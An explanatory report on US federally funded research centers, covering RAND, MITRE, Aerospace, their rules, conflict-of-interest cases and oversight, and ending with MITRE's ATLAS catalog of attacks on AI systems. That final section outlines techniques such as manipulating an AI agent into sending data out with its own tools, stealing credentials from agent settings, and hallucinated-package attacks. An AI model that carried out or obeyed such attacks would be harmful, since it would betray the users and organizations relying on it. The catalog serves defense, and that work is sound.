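# Federally Funded Research and Development Centers as a Model for Public-Interest AI Work

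## How the centers began and what rules they work under

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research organization that the US government pays for and a private contractor runs. The contractor can be a university, a nonprofit or a company. The center works under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, its sponsor, and has access to data that ordinary contractors do not. In exchange, it must avoid business interests that could bias its advice. Los Alamos National Laboratory and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory are FFRDCs, and the think tank RAND runs four.

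People who work on AI policy have taken an interest in FFRDCs because the companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, also run much of the safety testing on them and have a financial stake in the results. The government could test the models itself, but it would need specialists whom those companies pay very well. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that people in the 1940s already thought federal employment too rigid to attract and keep scientists, and that many still do. Contractors who run FFRDCs are exempt from many of the federal limits on pay and hiring. The Air Force faced a similar conflict of interest with bombers and missiles, and much of the FFRDC model grew out of its attempts to deal with it.

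### Wartime laboratories, RAND and MITRE

At the start of the Second World War, nearly all American scientists worked in universities and private industry, and the armed forces had no large research establishment. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress, describes how officials got scientists' help by signing contracts with universities instead of hiring scientists into government. MIT ran the Radiation Laboratory, which improved radar. Johns Hopkins University ran the Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked on a fuze that sets off a shell near its target. The University of California ran Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb.

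The Radiation Laboratory did the radar work and closed after the war. Gallo mistakenly credits that work to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and counts Lincoln among these wartime bodies. MIT set up Lincoln in 1951, at the request of the Air Force, Army and Navy, to work on air defense.

When the war ended, most scientists wanted to return to their universities, but the generals wanted to keep some of them. At a conference on October 1, 1945, planners in the Army Air Forces (soon to become the Air Force) considered how to do this. The planners thought civil service pay and personnel rules would stop them from assembling a first-rate team inside government, scientists would be hard to recruit for a project that officers ran directly, and a university would probably not want such secret work. Attaching the project to an existing company would at least get it started. So on March 2, 1946, the service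 gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract to study intercontinental warfare, called Project RAND, for "research and development". "Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship", the project's first report, came out two months later.

Douglas also sold aircraft to the military, and its competitors disliked having the service's planners on a rival's payroll. Douglas came to dislike the arrangement too, because its managers thought officials were withholding contracts the company would otherwise have won in order to look even-handed. Everyone agreed to separate the planning group from Douglas. The Ford Foundation provided the initial money, and the RAND Corporation incorporated in California in May 1948 as an independent nonprofit with its own board. It took over the Air Force contract that November, with about 300 employees.

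MITRE came out of Lincoln Laboratory ten years later. Lincoln had developed SAGE, a system that linked radars and computers so that controllers on the ground could direct interceptors against attacking aircraft. By 1958 SAGE was ready for service, but MIT regarded the work of putting it into service as a distraction from research. The Air Force lacked the engineers to do that work and did not want to hire a for-profit firm for fear of conflicts of interest. Lincoln's computer systems division therefore became a new nonprofit, the MITRE Corporation. Within a year MITRE had a second contract, for air traffic control, from the Federal Aviation Administration.

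### The Aerospace Corporation

One missile program did more than any other case to establish the idea of an adviser with nothing to sell. In February 1954, an Air Force committee reported that the United States could have an intercontinental missile by 1960. The program needed systems engineering, which meant drawing up the specifications, judging manufacturers' proposals, and making the parts from many firms work together. The Air Force could not do this in-house and wanted someone independent of the manufacturers, so it hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation.

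To do the work, Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers needed to see the government's confidential plans and the proprietary data of the companies building the missiles. The Air Force gave them access to both. The missile division grew into a unit called Space Technology Laboratories (STL). The Atlas and Thor missiles flew successfully before the end of 1957, well ahead of the committee's forecast.

STL's ownership created a conflict of interest. Ramo-Wooldridge had started with money from Thompson Products, which supplied parts to car and aircraft makers. Ramo-Wooldridge's Air Force contract barred it from making hardware, but Thompson Products had agreed to no such restriction. In 1958 the two companies merged to form TRW, with STL as a wholly owned subsidiary. STL helped the Air Force decide what to buy and read the private data of competing manufacturers, yet it now belonged to a company free to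 sell parts for the same missiles.

Procurement lawyers call this an organizational conflict of interest. The adviser might tilt its specifications and judgments toward its corporate affiliates' products, or tell those affiliates what it has learned about their rivals. Committees in both houses of Congress looked into STL between 1957 and 1959. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the conflict as a potential one and reports no instance in which STL favored its parent. Congress objected to STL's position, whether or not anyone had abused it. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a nonprofit on the model of RAND.

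TRW did not want to give up STL, so the Air Force, at Congress's request, asked a committee of private citizens to found a new organization. The Aerospace Corporation began on June 3, 1960, with a board of directors and a very large assignment but no staff. A week later it had a $1 million contract and a $5 million advance, and after six months it had more than 1,700 employees. Three-quarters of the staff came from STL. Aerospace also bought its first buildings from STL and paid STL as a subcontractor to keep the work going during the transition.

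Largely the same people went on advising the Air Force about the same missiles, but they now worked for a nonprofit. The Air Force had already tried a contractual promise to stay out of hardware, which failed because it bound only one company and the merger brought in another. A different for-profit engineering firm could have merged with a manufacturer, as Ramo-Wooldridge had. Bringing the work into government would have met the old hiring problem. A witness told the House Appropriations Committee that under the existing rules nobody could have set up such an organization inside government in the time available. A nonprofit has no shareholders who might sell it to a manufacturer, and the Air Force also insisted on a charter under which Aerospace's assets would pass to the government if the corporation dissolved.

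The Air Force also wrote clauses into the manufacturers' contracts that gave Aerospace a right of access to their plants, staff and information. It could insist on this because it was the customer, and a manufacturer that refused would have lost the sale.

The Air Force had a similar but smaller dispute at about the same time. In 1957 it hired Melpar, a maker of test equipment for the Defense Department, to run an office that would analyze future weapons. Other companies complained, and in 1958 RAND helped set up a nonprofit called Analytic Services to replace Melpar. Counting RAND's separation from Douglas, the solution three times in about a decade was to move the work from a company to a nonprofit.

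### Writing the rules down

By 1962 the government had 66 of these centers, 43 of them under the Defense Department, and no common rules for them. Each agency settled questions, such as who owned a center's buildings, as they came up.

The first official definition dates from November 1, 1967. The chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated the science agencies, sent out a memorandum that gave FFRDCs their present name and set criteria for them. As Gallo lists these, a center had to:

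- do research or development, or manage it, under the government's direction
- be a separate corporation, or a separate unit of its parent organization
- get at least 70 percent of its money from the government, typically from one agency
- have a relationship with that agency of about five years or more
- work mostly in facilities that the government owned or paid for
- have an average budget of at least $500,000 a year

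The Office of Technology Assessment calls this definition "more descriptive than prescriptive," because it fit most of the existing centers and some organizations that were not FFRDCs. The list omits conflicts of interest, although they were the reason Aerospace existed.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House, filled that gap with a policy letter in April 1984. The letter kept the 70 percent figure. It also required a center to meet a special need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively, to operate in the public interest without organizational conflicts of interest, and to open its affairs to its sponsor. It excluded organizations that mainly do routine quality control and testing, which would have been a problem for a center whose whole job was to run standard tests on AI models.

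In 1990 the government added a condensed version to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its general rulebook for purchasing, as section 35.017. This version left out the 70 percent threshold and the exclusion of routine testing, though a center still has to serve a "research or development need".

Most writing on FFRDCs cites Section 35.017, but that number is now out of date in practice. In 2025 the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the regulation, began rewriting all of it in plainer language. Its notice *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) announced the new Part 35 on July 24. Agencies could adopt the new text before formal rulemaking through a "class deviation", an order telling their contracting officers to use it, and according to the National Law Review, each had 30 days to do so. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition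 Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* took effect on February 1, 2026. Formal rulemaking came afterwards, and *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists Part 35 in the second batch.

The FFRDC rules are now in subpart 35.4. A side-by-side comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows little change of substance, though a few phrases are firmer. The new text forbids a center to use its privileged information to compete with industry, which the old text described as "not the Government's intent." The ban on competing, which used to cover responses to a federal request for proposals, now covers competing for federal contracts in general.

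### What a center gets and what it gives up

The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 35 (2025) gives an FFRDC special access to government data, employees and facilities, and to suppliers' data, including proprietary information. This is the general form of the Aerospace arrangement, and it has the same limit. Suppliers share their secrets because the government is buying from them and can write access into the contract. The FFRDC rules themselves do not require a company that sells nothing to the government to share information with a center. An AI developer might be in that position, or it might sell the government a finished service while keeping the details of its training to itself.

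In return for its access, an FFRDC may not compete with other organizations for federal contracts, except for the contract to run an FFRDC. MITRE's *FFRDCs* primer treats this ban as the rule that most sharply separates the centers from commercial contractors. MITRE has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning holds, because organizations would soon stop sharing data with a center that could then bid against them.

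However, the ban applies only to the center, not to its parent organization or the parent's other units. The CNA Corporation, which runs the Center for Naval Analyses for the Navy, set up a second division in 1993 to serve clients outside the FFRDC. So "independent" here describes a particular unit and its agreement, and anyone checking an operator for conflicts has to look at the rest of its business as well.

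The regulation does not require FFRDCs to be run by nonprofits, although their history might suggest that it does. An industrial firm may run one as long as the center is autonomous or clearly separate within the company. Leidos, a for-profit contractor, runs the government's cancer research laboratory at Frederick, Maryland, through a subsidiary. The Defense Department, however, accepts only nonprofits, according to MITRE.

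The agreement between sponsor and center lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. Before each renewal the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, how well the center has performed and kept its objectivity, and whether its managers control costs. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. These relationships can last for generations; RAND has run what is now Project Air Force since 1946. The long terms are meant to attract good people, who might not come for a contract that could end in a year.

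### Starting a new one

An agency that wants a new FFRDC can create it under its ordinary power to sign contracts. It does not need a special law, but it has to get through a series of steps:

1. It verifies that existing sources cannot meet the need effectively.
2. It publishes a notice at least 90 days before the contract action and asks for comments, unless a law requires the center.
3. It makes sure that the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work.
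4. It notifies the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
5. It sets up cost controls, and defines the mission clearly enough to tell the center's work from work that belongs to other contractors.
6. It makes sure that the center will be autonomous, free of organizational conflicts of interest and open with its sponsor, and that it will not go into manufacturing.
7. It gets the approval of the head of the agency.

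A commercial testing firm would object at the first step that it could do the job. The third step is harder than it looks, because an agency usually wants an FFRDC when it lacks experts, yet it needs some experts to judge whether the FFRDC is any good. A small, capable government office alongside the center would be enough to satisfy the rule.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 lets an agency choose an FFRDC's operator without open competition, though some agencies hold one anyway. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs. It also caps the staff time the department can buy from existing ones.

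### Types and present scale

The government sorts FFRDCs into three types. Laboratories develop and prototype new technology. Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify, choose and test complicated systems that other companies build. Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy. The spending figures below are sums of Gallo's fiscal year 2024 entries for individual centers.

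| Type | Centers | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 26 | $27.1 billion | Lincoln Laboratory, run by MIT |
| Systems engineering and integration | 5 | $3.3 billion | Aerospace's center for the Defense Department |
| Study and analysis | 10 | $0.9 billion | Project Air Force, run by RAND |

As of February 2026, twelve agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centers, with total spending of a little over $31 billion. About two-thirds of the money goes to the Energy Department's sixteen laboratories. The largest, Sandia, spent $4.6 billion, and the smallest FFRDC, which studies nuclear waste for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, spent $4.4 million. FFRDCs did 5 percent of federally funded research and development in 1953 and 17 percent in 2024.

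MITRE, Aerospace and RAND differ greatly in size. MITRE's six centers spent about $2.4 billion, including $1.4 billion at one Defense Department center. Aerospace's single center spent $1.3 billion, and RAND's four spent about $235 million. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsors one of MITRE's six, a cybersecurity center that spent $23.6 million. That agency also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government.

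## Results, independence and oversight since the 1960s

### RAND on nuclear war and Vietnam

RAND's best-known work concerned how to keep a nuclear war from starting. In 1951 the Air Force asked where it should build overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, thought the question left out the risk of a Soviet attack. Bases near the Soviet Union put American bombers close to their targets, but Soviet bombers could reach those bases just as easily, and a surprise attack might destroy most of the force on the ground. In 1954 Wohlstetter's team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling.

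Strategists call the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate second-strike capability. The idea led planners to count the weapons that would survive an attack. Suppose one country has 1,000 bombers and would lose 95 percent of them in a surprise attack, while another has 200 and would lose half. The first can retaliate with 50 bombers and the second with 100, so the smaller force is the better deterrent. The larger force might even tempt an enemy to strike first.

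According to the Office of Technology Assessment, strategic studies drew public attention to the research centers in the 1950s because their conclusions sometimes conflicted with military policy. Such work never occupied more than 1 percent of the centers' staff. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody knows what the Air Force would have worked out without RAND. Other people also worried about surprise attack, and a Navy program produced the missile submarines that became the safest part of the American deterrent.

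Critics blame the same methods for some of what went wrong in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, gave senior posts to former RAND economists, including Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, and had them compare military programs by cost and measured effect. Critics say this habit led officials to trust counts, such as the number of enemy dead, and neglect questions they couldn't answer by counting, such as how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. RAND also studied the war directly, interviewing prisoners and defectors for the Pentagon from 1964. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, told officials that bombing was wearing down the enemy's morale, but Konrad Kellen, a colleague who studied the interviews, concluded that the enemy would not give in.

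But numerical analysis also produced some of the better advice of the war. In 1967 Enthoven's office told McNamara that more troops would not wear the enemy down, because the enemy largely chose when to fight and so controlled its own losses. Officials received both good and bad analysis, some of it from the same institution, and for years they preferred the more optimistic analysis.

### Checking rockets before launch

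Aerospace's results are easier to judge, because a rocket either delivers its satellite or doesn't. The company that builds a military rocket checks its own work, and a government program office checks the company's. Aerospace then makes a separate assessment with its own models, data and laboratories. Pawlikowski, in *Mission Assurance*, described the system in 2008 as deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. It has three main reviews:

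1. Five or six months before launch, officials decide whether the rocket, launch site and crews are ready enough to ship the satellite.
2. One or two weeks before launch, the program offices, Aerospace and the contractors have to agree that the rocket and satellite are fit to fly. The commander of the Air Force's space acquisition center then certifies them.
3. Usually on the day before launch, officials decide whether to begin the countdown.

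Reviewers certify more than 2,000 items during the process. After the flight, Aerospace and the builder both review the data, even if nothing went wrong. Aerospace can only advise against a launch, but its advice goes to a commander who must sign the decision. Its staff also know a rocket's history, because an Aerospace engineer can stay with it for most of its development, while officers rotate through the program offices every few years.

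In one of Pawlikowski's examples, an engine bearing failed several acceptance tests. Aerospace's engineers concluded that a change to a weaker material was the probable cause and that low gearbox pressure during the first test firing had contributed. The Air Force screened the engines due to fly and replaced bearings where necessary.

In the early 1990s the government changed its launch checks as part of a wider reform of military purchasing. Three missions on the Titan IV, the Air Force's largest rocket, failed between August 1998 and April 1999. Getsy (1999), in *Air Force releases space launch review results*, put the losses at nearly $3 billion and attributed the failures to poor engineering and workmanship. Two commercial Delta III launches failed in the same period. The president asked for an explanation, and Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, led the Broad Area Review.

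Welch's group criticized the checks in place after the reform. Nobody was responsible for a rocket all the way from design to orbit. The group made 19 recommendations for existing rockets and their successors, including clearer accountability, more government engineering support and closer oversight. Pawlikowski summarizes the advice as a return to earlier methods.

National security launches then succeeded 100 times in a row, from April 1999 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *100 successful launches*) to April 10, 2014 (Schanz, 2014, *Space Launch Renaissance*). Historically, 94 to 95 percent of launches had succeeded. At 95 percent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is about 1 in 170 (0.95^100), so luck is a poor explanation.

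Aerospace's share of the credit is much harder to determine. In the same few years, the government rewrote its launch contracts to pay companies for keeping up their engineering staff and facilities, put one commander in charge of certification, and strengthened the reviews. It also replaced the Titan IV with newer rockets. The Congressional Research Service (2022) cites a Pentagon count of 91 straight successes for the program that buys the newer rockets. Aerospace was also already advising the Air Force when the Titans failed, so having an independent checker was clearly not enough to prevent failures.

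The people who diagnosed the problem also had some stake in the answer. Chang (2001), in *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability*, recounts how Aerospace's study of launch failures grew to support the Broad Area Review, and Welch was president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, another FFRDC operator. Whether a launch succeeded is also partly a matter of judgment. ULA, which builds the Vulcan rocket, called one launch a success while promising to find the root cause of a problem before the next flight. Still, this is about as strong as the evidence for an FFRDC gets. An organization testing AI models would wait much longer to learn whether it had been right, since a dangerous model can behave well for months.

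### Can a center contradict its sponsor?

The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a center's analysts can criticize an agency more easily than the agency's own employees can, even though a center that gets most of its money from one agency has an obvious reason to please it. An officer may find it difficult to criticize equipment that their own commander ordered, while a center's analysts work for someone else, sometimes deliberately in another city. The Office considered this distance from the agency at least as important as distance from industry.

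Centers sometimes give their sponsors unwelcome findings. In 2005 RAND analysts gave the Army a study that found fault with nearly every organization involved in planning the occupation of Iraq. The Army withheld the unclassified version they had prepared for the public. Michael Gordon reported this in The New York Times in February 2008, and RAND published a version later that year. The analysts were free to reach their own conclusions, but the Army controlled who could read them. An AI testing center could face the same problem unless its agreement with its sponsor settled in advance what it could publish.

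A sponsor can also use a center's reputation to support a decision it has already made. In 2006 the Air Force wanted to buy 60 F-22 fighters under a single three-year contract. The law allowed this only if the purchase met six conditions, including substantial savings over buying year by year. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006), the Pentagon settled on the multiyear purchase on December 20, 2005, and asked the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) to estimate the savings on January 26, 2006. IDA delivered its study on May 15, and the Air Force sent its justification to Congress the next day. The Air Force relied entirely on IDA for the savings figure of about $225 million.

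*Stepping Down Anyway*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that IDA researcher Richard Nelson told senators the study had found that its customer, the Air Force, had overestimated the savings. The purchase would have run into legal difficulty if IDA had found no savings, but the Pentagon had already included the purchase in its budget plan before IDA started work.

### Dennis Blair and the F-22

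Three senior senators questioned the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) because its president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, also sat on the board of EDO, a company that made missile launchers for the F-22. In *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 31,787 EDO shares and options in Blair's name. The senators asked for an investigation after The Washington Post reported the connection in July 2006.

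The inspector general found that Blair had broken IDA's conflict-of-interest rules by failing to step aside from its F-22 work. Blair was also a director of Tyco, which made small parts for the aircraft. The clearest breach involved an earlier IDA study of the F-22's costs, for which Blair sat on a senior review group. When Blair became president, he and the trustees' search committee had agreed he would stay out of studies concerning EDO. He decided on his own that the agreement didn't cover the cost study, reasoning that EDO was only a subcontractor and that the president should look after the quality of important work.

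The inspector general also found that the conflict had not changed the results. Six analysts who worked on both studies testified that they remembered Blair doing little in the cost study beyond making some encouraging remarks at the opening meeting and attending two reviews. In the savings study, Blair signed the initial order and read progress reports. EDO's share of the F-22 program was less than half of 1 percent. By the time the inspector general reported in November, Blair had left EDO's board, given away the shares and resigned from IDA.

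IDA had the right written rules on conflicts of interest. The Defense Department had approved them, staff knew them well, and Blair had listed his EDO and Tyco directorships on a disclosure form every year. The people responsible for oversight at IDA still failed to notice that Blair, its president, was working on a study he should have avoided. IDA relied on people to disqualify themselves, which works badly when the person with the conflict runs the organization.

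In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers and, according to Gallo, concluded that all five had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with federal and departmental rules. This offers some reassurance, but IDA in 2005 might have passed much of the same review. Checking who stepped aside, and from which studies, would provide better evidence. The later dispute over RAND's AI funding raised a related worry about an institution's donors.

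### Shelter from competition

Private contractors have long complained that FFRDCs get work without bidding for it. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, agreed in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of the centers' work was unjustified and bad for the Defense Department in the long run. In 2012 the Professional Services Council, the trade association for government contractors, whose members stood to get the work, argued that private firms were at least as good at systems engineering. It added that a 2009 law on weapons purchasing had helped create a sizable group of firms free of conflicts of interest. But it conceded that some FFRDC laboratories had facilities that neither government nor industry could match.

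The Defense Business Board, another advisory panel, took a middle position in 2016. Its members, mostly business people, thought for-profit firms could by then supply most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could. They still saw good reasons to use a center when the work involved potential conflicts of interest, competitors' confidential information or long experience that no firm had. By that standard, there is a stronger case for using a center to review several AI developers' confidential information than to run a published test that any competent firm could run.

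From fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress required the Energy Department to put the contracts to operate its laboratories out to bid unless the secretary granted a waiver. A commission on the subject argued in 2003 that competition imposes discipline that oversight alone cannot. In 2009 the department concluded that in most cases the new contractors had done no better than the old ones, and that the improvements might have happened anyway. Each competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million.

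The department was judging a process it had to administer, so its lack of enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. But changing operators is less of a change than it sounds. When the department replaced the contractor at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems, the new partnership included the University of California, which had also been part of the old one. Few organizations know how to run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so the threat of dismissal carries less weight.

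### Too little oversight, and too much

GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the department's FFRDC program did not receive yearly information on the centers' performance. Without it, the office could not easily spot duplicated work or tell whether the centers still served the department's priorities. GAO recommended requiring each sponsor to report this information every year. In May 2026 Gallo still listed that requirement as one Congress could impose.

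The Department of Homeland Security did little better in GAO's 2024 review. Its process for coordinating research could miss some projects its agencies gave to FFRDCs, so the department risked paying for the same work twice. The department surveyed users of the centers' work, but the responses were incomplete, and the program office did not thoroughly analyze the written comments.

The Energy Department has drawn the opposite complaint. In 2013 the conservative Heritage Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and a third think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wrote that the department micromanaged its laboratories. They said hundreds of federal employees at site offices reviewed decisions that should have been left to research teams and managers. They wanted the department to punish a laboratory that failed instead of responding to each failure with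 new rules for every laboratory.

Los Alamos shut down for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. GAO has had concerns about the Department of Energy's contract management since the early 1990s.

Both complaints can be true, because the agencies were doing too much of one kind of oversight and too little of another. Energy Department officials were approving decisions about safety, money and management. GAO wanted the other two departments to find out whether the research was good and whether anyone used it, which a sponsor cannot learn by approving purchases. Since 2002, the Energy Department has tried to check fewer individual transactions and rely more on performance data that the laboratories collect about themselves. This saves effort, but the National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013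 that the department first had to make sure each laboratory's system could catch problems.

### The ban on new defense centers and the staff-year cap

Congress limits the Defense Department's centers more bluntly. Its yearly defense spending law renews the ban on new centers and caps staff time at a number of "staff years of technical effort", which the department divides among its existing centers. Since a staff year costs money, the cap also limits each center's defense income. Supporters expect the cap to make officials choose their most important projects and to keep centers from drifting into work that others could do.

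Defense officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centers was well above the cap, so they had to put off some work until later years. The Defense Business Board doubted that the department divided the staff years very rigorously. The cap also has a large gap because it does not cover the same centers' work for other agencies.

While the ban stands, the Pentagon cannot set up a new AI center, and any AI work it gives to an existing center takes limited staff years away from other work. The Commerce Department and other civilian agencies face neither restriction.

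### Cuts and contracts in 2025 and 2026

The five-year agreement between a sponsor and its center does not include a five-year budget. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found that less than a tenth of the Defense Department's FFRDC money had its own line in the budget. Most of the money came from the programs that the centers worked on, which agencies can cut one at a time.

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled more than $28 million of MITRE contracts, and that April MITRE announced 442 layoffs in Virginia. The cancellations equaled only about 1 percent of what MITRE's six centers had spent in fiscal 2024.

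That same month MITRE nearly lost its funding for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), its public list of software flaws. CVE gives each flaw a number so that software companies, their customers and government agencies know they are discussing the same one. MITRE runs the list through its Homeland Security FFRDC, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency pays for it. On April 15 a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. The agency extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. By then, several board members had decided that the list should not depend on a single government, and they announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over.

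The Pentagon considered the future of its own centers in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of the department's research organizations in January. In March, a Reagan Institute report also called for an audit. Eric Snelgrove, a contributor to the report, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that the aim was to make sure laboratories and FFRDCs were not duplicating or competing with commercial industry.

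Joseph Jewell, the assistant defense secretary who led Hegseth's review, published the results on June 24. His team visited 30 sites, including 30 percent of the department's FFRDCs. They found no case for merging or closing institutions because "most overlap is driven by mission need," as quoted in Air Force Times. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* describes 14 recommendations, most of which concern buildings, staffing and procedures. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026) reports that the largest sum is for a protected fund to repair and replace old laboratories. Bennet's *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (2026) adds that officials promised an implementation plan.

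Jewell's team also found that the military's main in-house laboratories had lost about 14 percent of their workforce through a federal hiring freeze, a resignation program and other disruptions. FFRDC employees work for contractors, which are not subject to federal hiring freezes, but MITRE's layoffs show that these jobs are not safe either. In July 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon gave RAND's National Defense Research Institute a task order worth $452.5 million, according to Jamison (2026), in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*. The institute spent $71.5 million in fiscal 2024, so the order would pay for more than six years of work at that rate.

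## AI work at MITRE and RAND since 2020

MITRE and RAND do a good deal of work on AI, much of it outside the FFRDCs they run. Companies pay for part of MITRE's best-known AI project, a public catalog of attacks called ATLAS, and a foundation has given RAND millions of dollars for work on AI and biosecurity. The FFRDC rules apply only to the centers, so whether they cover a project depends on who pays for it and under what agreement.

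### ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems

In October 2020, MITRE and Microsoft published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with contributions from 11 organizations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Researchers had been finding ways to attack machine learning systems for years but, as CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains, they described the attacks in scattered papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a survey in which 25 of 28 businesses lacked the tools to secure their machine learning. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* gives what looks like the same result as 89 percent of organizations, which makes the survey sound much larger.

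The partners renamed the matrix ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in 2021. The version MITRE (2021) put online that June had 30 attack techniques and 13 case studies. By autumn 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). In August 2026 the security company Expel, citing MITRE in *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, reported 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reported 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

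MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how hackers break into ordinary computer networks. The catalog has four main kinds of entry:

- **Tactics** are what an attacker wants at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data.
- **Techniques** are ways to get it, such as tricking an AI agent into sending the data out with its own tools.
- **Mitigations** are defenses, linked to the techniques they work against.
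- **Case studies** break an attack into steps and match each step to a technique.

MITRE (2026) defines 16 tactics in its July 2026 data. Fourteen also appear in ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a company's network behaves much the same whether the target is a database or an AI model. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access the attacker has to the model, from using a public product built on it to knowing its internals. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practice on or corrupting the target model.

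MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it can work, "demonstrated" means that testers have used it on a realistic system, and "realized" means that real attackers have used it. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says the case studies include both real attacks and realistic exercises by red teams, testers who play the part of attackers. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but one of its own examples is an exercise by Microsoft's red team.

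### A tax fraud, step by step

One of the real attacks defeated a facial recognition system at a tax office. Two people in China set up a shell company and used the local government's tax system to send invoices to supposed clients. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, dates the start of the scheme to 2018 and puts the proceeds at $77 million. In outline, the attack fits the matrix like this:

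| Tactic | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| Resource Development | Acquired equipment for the fraud |
| AI Model Access | Showed a generated video to the service that checked users' faces |
| Initial Access | Passed the check and entered the tax system as the victim |
| Impact | Sent invoices and collected the money |

PromptRiskDB shows no mitigation for the step of acquiring equipment, which is reasonable, since a tax office can't control what fraudsters buy. It has to stop them at the face check or notice the invoices afterwards. Other organizations that use face checks can go through the same steps to check whether they would have caught the attack.

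Many attacks on AI systems don't involve fooling a model. In the ShadowRay case, which Colter and colleagues describe, the weakness was in Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many computers. One of its functions didn't check whether users had permission to submit jobs. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans left it out. Over seven months, attackers stole data and used other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

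### Generative AI and agents

MITRE and Microsoft began adding more attacks on generative AI in November 2023. One technique from 2024 exploits hallucinations. If a language model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious software under that name and wait for someone to install it. The mitigations added that year include limits on a model's output, logs of who has used it, and a "bill of materials" listing the models and other AI components in a product.

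Manipulating an AI agent can do more harm than making an ordinary chatbot give a bad answer, because the agent might send emails or change a company's records. In 2025 MITRE worked with Zenity, a security company, on the catalog's first set of techniques aimed at agents. These include reading an agent's settings to learn which tools it can use, and stealing passwords stored there. That October MITRE also added a tactic called Lateral Movement, for attackers who move from one system to another. In describing it, MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary users.

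Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from the latest round of work, which ended with the April 2026 updates. MITRE now updates the catalog monthly and has begun publishing rapid reports on major incidents. In February 2026 it investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones attackers rely on. Blocking one of these should disrupt more attacks than blocking one that attackers could easily replace.

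### Who reports incidents, and who uses the catalog

In September 2024, MITRE opened a website for reporting AI incidents. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing it. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for a trusted group that receives anonymized reports from others, which gives companies a reason to take part. Christina Liaghati, who led MITRE's work on trustworthy AI, told IT Brew that the form has few required fields to make reporting easy (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024).

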